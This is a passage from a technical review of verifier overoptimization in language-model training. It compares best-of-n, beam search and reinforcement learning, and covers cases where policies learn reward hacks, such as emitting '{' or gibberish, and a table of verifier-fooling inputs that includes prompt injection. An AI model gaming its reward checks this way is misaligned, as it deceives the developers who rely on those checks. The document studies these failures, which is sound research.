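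Best-of-n in these experiments added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total, so a single overrated solution seldom won. Beam search chose its final answer the same way, which keeps the comparison fair. But the lack of a decline on easy problems doesn't show that plain best-of-n, which returns the single highest-scoring solution, would also have avoided one.

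A system can also apply the verifier every few steps, rather than at every step or only once per solution. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) introduces a search method with an adjustable interval between checks. Adapting the interval improved accuracy by up to 3.1 percent over beam search and 3.6 percent over best-of-n, while using less than half the compute.

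### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws solutions without a verifier. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, as provers. They guided the beam search with either a process verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data or an outcome value model, an outcome verifier that estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the correct answer.

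The experiments consisted of four tests. In the GSM8K and MATH tests, the training and test problems came from the same distribution. The other two tests used only DeepSeekMath and left one of MATH's five difficulty levels out of training. In one, the models were trained on levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 and tested on level 4. In the other, they were trained on levels 1 to 4 and tested on level 5, the hardest.

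Sample size here means the number of complete solutions a method returns. To return b solutions, beam search chose among 8b candidates at each step, so it used more computation than repeated sampling at the same sample size. The gold measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution had the correct answer.

Guided search led at small sample sizes but fell behind as the sample size grew. On GSM8K, search with the process verifier led by more than 20 points at a sample size of 1, but it had fallen behind by 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the outcome value model fell behind at a sample size of 4 and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

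The table shows how many percentage points guided search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling on MATH, with DeepSeekMath as the prover.

| Test problems | Outcome value model, 1 sample | Outcome value model, 32 samples | Process verifier, 1 sample | Process verifier, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
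| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 samples were mostly larger on harder problems, and larger still when the training data excluded the difficulty level being tested. The process verifier did worse than the outcome value model on MATH, whereas Lightman and colleagues' process verifier had beaten their outcome verifier. Yu and colleagues suspect that the Math-Shepherd labels, which were noisy and sometimes missing, caused the poor result. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about process verifiers in general.

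Guided search fell behind repeated sampling, but its coverage kept rising with sample size, so this result alone does not show overoptimization. A second experiment came closer to showing it, by keeping b at 8 and increasing the number of candidates from which the verifier chose at each step. Selection became stronger and nothing else changed, yet coverage did not improve and in some cases fell.

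To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined the partial solutions at every step of searches guided by the outcome value model, with b = 8 and K = 64. They had the prover complete each partial solution several times (4 times on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches, the prover had produced valid partial solutions but the verifier had ranked all of them too low to be kept. In the rest, the prover had produced no valid candidate at some step. As with hard labels, a flawed partial solution can count as valid if a completion reaches the correct answer by luck, so these figures may overstate how often the verifier caused the failure.

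Most of the wrong pruning happened where valid candidates were rare. In an analysis of the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate grew with the number of candidates, but the share for which the verifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, leveled off or fell.

Choosing candidates by a weighted random draw instead of strict ranking kept a valid candidate more often in all four tests. The gain was 1.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K and 5.3 to 11.8 points on the levels left out of training. At the highest setting, candidates with scores of 0 and 1 would have had nearly equal chances, yet the draw still beat the verifier's ranking. One possible reason is that the top-ranked candidates resembled each other and so tended to be wrong together.

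These results seem to conflict with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search is harmful on *easy* problems, but the two studies measured success differently. For both methods, Snell and colleagues graded one final answer that a verifier had helped to choose. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any returned solution was correct, as if a perfect judge made the final choice. Under that rule, extra wrong solutions do no harm and variety is valuable, especially on hard problems. The rule suits tasks such as formal theorem proving, where a program can check every proof, but a developer who must pick a single answer using an imperfect verifier can't achieve the coverage of repeated sampling.

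### Experiments that found no decline

Many experiments show accuracy rising or leveling off, but few use enough samples to rule out a later fall. Suppose one solution in 10,000 is wrong and outscores every correct one. Even if the samples always include a correct solution, best-of-n loses 0.2 points of accuracy at n = 16, 1.3 points at n = 128 and 17 points at n = 1,860. On a test of 500 problems, an accuracy of around 70 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so an experiment that stops at 128 samples could easily miss the loss. Lightman and colleagues' experiment, which used 1,860 samples, would probably have revealed it. Their result is much better evidence of a robust verifier than a curve that rises to n = 16 or 128.

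Several newer experiments tested only small numbers of samples. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), accuracy on hard problems with verifier-weighted voting rose from 45.0 percent with 2 samples to 50.7 with 4, 54.3 with 8 and 56.5 with 16. Each doubling added less than the one before, but accuracy was still rising at 16 samples. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to choose among only six to eight proofs. The benefit of having the model judge each proof repeatedly leveled off at about 32 judgments. Repeated judging averages out random errors but not mistakes the verifier makes every time.

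A best-of-n curve can also level off because further samples from the prover add little. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compares a strong prover, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a weaker one. Best-of-n stopped improving at small n with the strong prover but kept improving with the weaker one, which needed more attempts to produce even one correct solution.

Evidence on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, is thinner. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests process verifiers on six provers, including an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It reports accuracy averaged over n = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, which would hide a peak within that range, and its largest n is well below the 400 samples at which Cobbe and colleagues' verifier peaked.

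Voting still helps with recent verifiers. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), score-weighted voting beat plain best-of-n with 128 samples by more than 10 points on average. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both prover and verifier. With weighted voting on MATH problems, it kept its advantage over a model trained only as a prover up to 512 samples. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a version that writes short solutions did better with weighted voting than with plain best-of-n when given eight or more samples.

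## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

The most detailed comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning comes from work on preference reward models. Gao and colleagues optimized against the same reward models with both methods and found that gold reward rises and then falls along a different curve for each.

### A reward model in place of human judges

The reward model that took the place of human judges had 6 billion parameters. The experiment had five steps.

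1. Sample pairs of responses to written instructions from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations.
2. In each pair, mark the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which a tenth served as a test set.
3. Train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.
4. Optimize a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy. Use either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.
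5. Score the results with the gold model.

They shifted all rewards so that the base policy averaged zero and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

The gold model makes its own mistakes, which this setup can't reveal. It also has the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to resemble each other, so the results might not transfer to human judgment.

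### Two curves and their peaks

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. They think α is smaller than the slope of the proxy reward because of ordinary noise in the proxy.

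The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

To illustrate with invented constants, suppose α = 1 for both methods, with β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then reaches its peak gold reward of 1 at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Its gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and its gain falls to zero at 55 nats.

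Since the constants are invented, these peaks don't show which method is better, but some differences hold for any constants. Best-of-n loses its whole gain by the time the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, while reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times. The peak for reinforcement learning is also harder to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β is a fifth smaller in the examples above, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 to 6.3 nats, but the reinforcement learning peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats.

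*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers an explanation of the square root. If the base policy's gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within a given KL divergence of the base policy can raise the average gold reward by more than σ√(2·KL). This limit would apply even with a perfect proxy. At 4 nats, for example, the gain can't exceed about 2.8 standard deviations.

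Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold reward accurately. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less stringently, by fitting it to the early part of runs that they had already seen in full. This formula also can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. They tried a version with ln(1 + d), which has a finite slope there, but it extrapolated worse.

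*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. Its extrapolations were consistently too low, so the gap between proxy and gold reward is harder to forecast than the gold reward itself.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline. In best-of-n, drawing ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3 nats of divergence. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, since each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

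A policy can also move away from the base policy in ways that don't affect the reward. Suppose a solution has ten places where the base policy chooses between two equally good phrasings with equal probability. If training happens to fix one phrasing in each place, the KL divergence rises by 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, and neither reward changes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that a policy's language can drift arbitrarily far while training still maximizes the reward. The theorem doesn't imply that drift will happen, and the paper hypothesizes that it occurs mainly when a task requires reasoning that is new to the model. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior greatly while adding little KL divergence.

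Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n. Reinforcement learning therefore looks better if a developer can stop each method at its peak, even though best-of-n looks better at equal KL divergence.

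A KL penalty did not improve that peak. Runs with different penalties had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The size of the policy made little difference to overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same proxy–gold gap. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a more recent experiment found a similar result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to satisfy lists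 of medical criteria as judged by a weak language model. At all three sizes, a stronger panel of judges rejected about 39 percent of the criteria that the weak judge considered newly satisfied at first, and about 64 percent by the end.

### How each method changes a solution's probability

Best-of-n can increase a solution's probability by at most a factor of n. It can return a solution y only if y is among the n samples, which happens with probability at most n·π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the probability of y under the base policy.

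Most solutions come nowhere near that limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each solution when no two have the same score:

πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Here F(y) is the chance that a random solution scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If each individual solution is rare, best-of-n multiplies the probability of one at quantile u by about n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 100, this is 100 for the highest-scoring solution and 37 for one at the 99th percentile. Solutions below roughly the 95th percentile become *less* likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the solutions that best-of-n returns gives

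KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is the formula that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n.

The factor-n limit also bounds the verifier's average error on the solutions that best-of-n selects. If the verifier's root-mean-square error on the base policy's solutions is ε, this average is at most ε√n. With ε = 0.05, the proxy–gold gap can't exceed 0.2 at n = 16 or 0.5 at n = 100. More generally, the bound is ε√C, where C is the average factor by which a method has multiplied the probabilities of the solutions it returns. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any selection method, there are cases where it falls short of the best comparable policy by at least ε√C/4, with C now measured for that policy.

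Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit of this kind because its changes compound. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized update with a penalty for moving away from the *current* policy. Each update multiplies a solution's probability by exp(ηA), where A is its advantage and η the step size, and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose one solution's advantage stays 0.1 higher than another's and η is 0.5. Each update raises the odds of the first against the second by 5 percent, but 200 updates raise them by a factor of 22,000.

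GRPO can also turn tiny differences in score into large advantages, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven of eight solutions score 0.90 and the eighth scores 0.91, the eighth has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6. It would have the same advantage if it scored 0.99.

Compounding has limits in practice. A solution with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, and a very rare one may never appear during training. For example, a solution with probability 0.001 appears in less than 1 percent of groups of eight samples. Rad and colleagues also find that without the penalty, GRPO scales each solution's update by its current probability, so rare solutions gain probability more slowly.

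But reinforcement learning can reach a solution in stages. The prover would almost never write ten of the filler steps from the discussion of beam search in a row. If the verifier gives extra credit for every filler step, reinforcement learning can first favor solutions with three or four, then sample from a policy that writes more filler, and so approach ten gradually. Best-of-n can't build on earlier selections because it always samples from the original prover.

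### The rare blind spot under reinforcement learning

A simple formula describes where reinforcement learning ends up if it maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty. Let the penalty be the KL divergence from the base policy divided by a strength λ. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the optimal policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z,

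where r(y) is the verifier's score and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is exponential tilting. A larger λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. Real training only approximates this policy, partly because it updates shared weights instead of setting each probability separately.

The first row of the table below repeats the base probabilities from the earlier three-class example. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the verifier now scores deceptive solutions 1.0, correct ones 0.9 and ordinary wrong ones 0. This ranks the classes in the same order as before, so the best-of-n results don't change.

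| Strength λ | Penalty multiplier 1/λ | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Deceptive | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (base policy) | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 8.7 | 0.115 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| 57 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 6.8 |

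Accuracy peaks at λ = 8.7. A penalty multiplier of 0.04, the value that Wang, Li and colleagues chose, is already past the peak here, although accuracy has fallen only to 96 percent. Deceptive solutions become as common as correct ones when

0.001 · exp(λ) = 0.3 · exp(0.9λ), so λ = 10 · ln 300 = 57.

Best-of-n produces the same mixture at n = 693, where the chance of drawing no deceptive solution is one half. Both mixtures therefore have a KL divergence of 3.4 nats from the base policy, but the usual formula for best-of-n gives 5.5 nats.

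The formula is wrong here because it assumes that no two solutions have the same score. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, and they show how loose that bound can be. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can never diverge from it by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. In the three-class example, the true divergence can't exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is the divergence of a model that always returns a deceptive solution.

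If the verifier instead gave slightly different scores to the solutions within each class, 5.5 nats would be about right. Best-of-n would then also favor some correct solutions over others, which changes the distribution but not the accuracy. Gao and colleagues' reward models score long texts on a continuous scale, so ties should be rare. Any error would overstate the KL divergence of their best-of-n runs, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning needed more.

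The rarity of the blind spot limits its effect on best-of-n much more than on reinforcement learning. Suppose deceptive solutions have a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a thousand. Best-of-n then needs a million times as many samples, about 693 million, before half of its answers are deceptive. Exponential tilting reaches that point at λ = 195, only 3.4 times the previous strength. Deceptive solutions too rare to matter for best-of-n could therefore make up most of a fully optimized policy's answers, if training ever finds them.

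### Rankings and score gaps

In this example, exponential tilting has a higher peak accuracy than best-of-n, at 99.1 percent compared with 98.1 percent. Tilting does better because the score gap between correct and ordinary wrong solutions is nine times the gap between deceptive and correct ones, so it almost eliminates ordinary wrong solutions before it does much to amplify deceptive ones. If correct solutions scored 0.5 instead of 0.9, the two gaps would be equal, and tilting's peak accuracy would drop to 85 percent.

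Best-of-n would still peak at 98.1 percent, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026) emphasize in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that rescaling the scores, or any other change that preserves their order, has no effect on best-of-n. Such a change can have a large effect on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For example, a developer might use the verifier's log-odds as the reward instead of its probability, which stretches the differences near 0 and 1. The higher peak that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the spacing of their reward models' scores, and a verifier could produce the opposite result.

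When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-n and exponential tilting are nearly equivalent. Tilting with strength λ multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring solution by about λ, and best-of-n multiplies it by n. Khalaf and colleagues also test a version of best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. With evenly spread scores, it achieves the same average proxy reward as exponential tilting with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence.

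Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with exponential tilting in an updated version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses, then either applied best-of-n or reweighted the responses by exp(λr). As the proxies' training data increased, the peak gold reward grew in nearly the same way with both methods. This is limited evidence about reinforcement learning, however, because reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 responses can't multiply any response's weight by more than 8,192. The experiment therefore imposes the same kind of limit on tilting that best-of-n has.

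### What does not carry over to verifiers

Gao and colleagues' curves assume a gold reward with no upper or lower limit, and both formulas decline forever after the peak. Accuracy must stay between 0 and 1, so neither formula can describe it over the whole range. Reaching perfect accuracy with a perfect verifier also takes only limited optimization. If the prover is right with probability p, keeping its correct solutions in their original proportions and dropping the rest gives a KL divergence of ln(1/p), which is 1.2 nats for p = 0.3 and 4.6 nats for p = 0.01. In the three-class example, both methods peak at about 1.2 nats. The peak's location therefore depends heavily on the problem's difficulty, and constants fitted to open-ended instructions don't help predict it.

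The rise and fall does occur with a bounded gold reward. Huang and colleagues applied best-of-n to GSM8K with the preference reward model OASST and several provers. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing.

However, the best-of-n curve can change direction more than once, contrary to a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues that it does so at most once for any bounded gold reward. Suppose the highest-scoring millionth of solutions is correct, the next thousandth is deceptive, and the rest are as in the example. Accuracy is 98 percent at n = 16, about 1 percent at n = 10,000 and almost 100 percent at n = 10 million. A developer who sees accuracy fall therefore can't be certain that it will keep falling, though no one would choose to rely on such a recovery.

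Many verifiers only accept or reject. Exponential tilting then multiplies the probability of every accepted solution by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay fixed. If the verifier in the example accepts both correct and deceptive solutions, accuracy levels off at 99.7 percent, as it did for best-of-n with random tie-breaking. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that such a ceiling holds for code selected with imperfect unit tests, whatever the computing budget. Extra samples can still make the system less useful if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, because they give the verifier more chances to accept something wrong. Under that assumption, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

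Actual reinforcement learning can behave worse than exponential tilting even with accept-or-reject scores. The result depends largely on whether the verifier's errors are random. Rad and colleagues assume random errors, with a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F. If T is greater than F, their model of GRPO eventually removes the wrong solutions, and the errors only slow it down. With T − F = 0.5, training takes about twice as long as with a perfect verifier. If T is smaller than F, accuracy falls toward zero. They saw the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificial errors added to the reward.

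That assumption fails when the verifier has a blind spot, because it then accepts the same kind of wrong solution every time. In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO favors whichever kind of fully rewarded solution was most common at the start. Training would therefore tend to suppress a rare deceptive solution that earns the same reward as a common correct one, but it could settle on a deceptive solution that started out more common than the correct one.

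Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when false positives take over in a model with shared weights. Their verifier accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones, all with a reward of 1. Let g, h and w be the directions in which a change to the weights most increases the log-probability of correct solutions, false positives and rejected solutions, respectively, and let q be the share of false positives among accepted solutions. That share grows whenever

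(h − g) · (g − w) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the change that favors correct solutions over rejected ones also favors false positives over correct ones. This can happen when a shortcut is easier to learn than the real method. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so an increase in false positives can lead to further increases. Correctness falls once the loss from the growing share of false positives outweighs the gain from more accepted solutions.

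In simulations with a simple policy, the effect of training on correctness depended on the initial share of false positives among accepted responses. When that share was 10 percent, correctness improved throughout training. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the beginning. The 30 percent curve has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' curves, even though the verifier never scores a wrong response above a correct one.

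Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent false positives and 40 percent rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers designed the task to offer a shortcut, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, but it does show that accept-or-reject scores alone aren't enough to prevent overoptimization.

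## Reinforcement learning against outcome verifiers

Moya and colleagues designed their digit task around a shortcut. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw a learned outcome verifier fail in ordinary mathematics training, where the policy had to find a shortcut by itself.

### From one false positive to collapse

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Huang and colleagues trained it with GRPO, starting from the pretrained model, on a set of mathematics problems with known answers called DeepScaleR. The verifier had two stages:

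1. A program compared the policy's final answer with the answer key and gave a reward of 1 if its rules could match them.
2. If the program rejected the answer, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters compared the answer with the key, reasoned in writing, and returned 1 or 0.

The second stage was meant to accept correct answers that the program had rejected, such as 45° where the key has π/4. The language model could overturn a rejection but not an acceptance, so a wrong answer passed if either stage accepted it.

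Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this small language model to judge answers. They had both it and GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 problems, then trained it on about 20,000 of its own written judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also provided the gold reward by grading the policy's solutions to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

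For about 450 iterations, the proxy and gold rewards stayed close. Then the proxy reward surged, but the gold reward did not. Toward the end of the run, the gold reward fell steeply and accuracy on the test benchmarks collapsed. Most of the outputs that fooled the verifier were single characters, such as "{", or long strings of meaningless text.

Under GRPO, such an output can spread from one lucky sample. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem, and the verifier rejects seven wrong ones and accepts the eighth, which is just "{". The "{" then gets the same large advantage that a lone correct solution would. Unlike a correct solution, "{" is the same for every problem, so what the policy learns from this group carries over to all the others. Each iteration covered 1,024 problems with eight solutions each. By iteration 450 the policy had written about 3.7 million solutions,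 so even a very rare output had many chances to appear. The run also had no KL penalty to limit the output's spread.

The trick can be worthwhile for the policy even if it usually fails. When Huang and colleagues later tested this verifier with meaningless symbols as answers, it accepted 29.5 percent of them. At that rate, a symbol receives more reward on average than a real attempt at any problem the policy solves less than 29.5 percent of the time. Once most outputs are such symbols, few groups contain a correct solution to reinforce, so the policy is unlikely to recover.

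Reporting only the best checkpoint would have hidden the collapse. That checkpoint averaged 55.6 percent on six benchmarks, slightly above the 55.0 percent from a run that used the program alone. The failure recurred on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the best checkpoint reached 55.5 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for the program alone. On a set of general science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. The policy trained on them scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, slightly below its 36.4 percent before training.

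Other learned judges have failed in similar ways. In a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and the policy got stuck producing them within about 170 steps.

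### Higher accuracy, lower robustness

Huang and colleagues tested the verifier on a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, since those are the ones it would judge in training. Fine-tuning raised its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, from 0.49 to 0.62. Yet the original model, used in the same two-stage setup on DeepScaleR, led to no divergence and produced a better policy, with a benchmark average of 57.3 percent.

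The researchers then tested many verifiers on 471 problems, replacing the policy's answer with text designed to fool the verifier. The table shows how often each of three verifiers accepted this text, as a percentage. The third, xVerify-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter model that another group fine-tuned to check answers.

| Text given as the answer | 1.5B model before fine-tuning | 1.5B model after fine-tuning | xVerify-3B |
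|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading opening phrase | 21.7 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Answer explanation | 25.5 | 27.6 | 1.1 |
| Empty symbol | 23.6 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | 20.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| HTML or Markdown | 13.6 | 15.5 | 0.6 |
| Prompt injection | 5.3 | 16.1 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning made the 1.5-billion-parameter model easier to fool in five of the six categories. The exception was gibberish, one of the two tricks the policy used. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because only the fine-tuned model saw the original problem in its prompt.

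The untuned model was also vulnerable, since it accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit it, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the same policy did exploit the fine-tuned version. Chance may also have contributed, since a policy learns an exploit only if it happens to produce it and is rewarded. A run without hacking therefore doesn't show that a verifier is robust.

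xVerify-3B was both more accurate than the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model and much harder to fool. It is a discriminative verifier, meaning that it gives its verdict directly, while the others are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues used it in the second stage of another DeepScaleR run. The proxy and gold rewards never differed by more than 0.004, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination was still at its highest, 21.7 percent, at step 550.

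They offer two reasons for its robustness. Misleading text can steer a generative verifier's written reasoning, but a discriminative verifier has no such reasoning to steer. And training on nothing but the choice between correct and incorrect may teach a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text. However, xVerify-3B is twice as large as the verifier that failed and had different training data, so the reinforcement learning runs don't isolate the effect of the format. The attack tests are more telling, because a version of xVerify with only half a billion parameters accepted at most 0.4 percent in every category. (Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool, though not always.)

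Fine-tuning a generative verifier doesn't always end in collapse. Another group's fine-tuned generative verifier, general-verifier, accepted 18 percent of the gibberish answers and 6 percent of the empty symbols. When it was used in the second stage, the policy's benchmark average on Skywork-OR1 rose from 58.7 to 60.6 percent.

How a system combines rules with a learned judge also matters. In Froger, Andrews and colleagues' *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use simulated phone apps, an agent's actions must pass both exact checks and a language model's review, which covers only flexible content such as the text of an email. On 450 hand-labeled runs, this verifier had a precision of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for a language model judging alone. An agent that fools the judge must still pass the exact checks, whereas fooling the language model was enough in Huang and colleagues' setup.

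### Grading against a rubric

A verdict of 1 or 0 suits questions with a known answer. For open-ended questions, developers can instead give the verifier a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for each question. The verifier checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracks how such a verifier fails during training. Its main policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered medical and science questions. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, and the gold reward came from a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Before training, false positives made up 10.3 percent of the weak verifier's verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8 percent on science criteria. For the strong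 verifier, the figures were 4.8 and 5.5 percent.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N.

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40 percent. Because rejection must be unanimous, the measure tends to undercount errors.

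Under the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39 to about 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. The verifier's reward kept climbing, while the panel's reward improved much less and leveled off. Under the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science questions, with no upward trend.

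The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit the verifier. Suppose the verifier wrongly credits 40 new criteria in every interval because its verdicts fluctuate. If the policy meets 60 new criteria per interval early in training and only 20 later, the rate rises from 40 to 67 percent, even though the number of errors hasn't changed.

HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, provides firmer evidence. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked there at step 200 with a score of 0.293, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. Each setting was run only once, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

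A language model sorted 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit by the cause of the error. In 36 percent of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35 percent, the verifier credited something the response never stated. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

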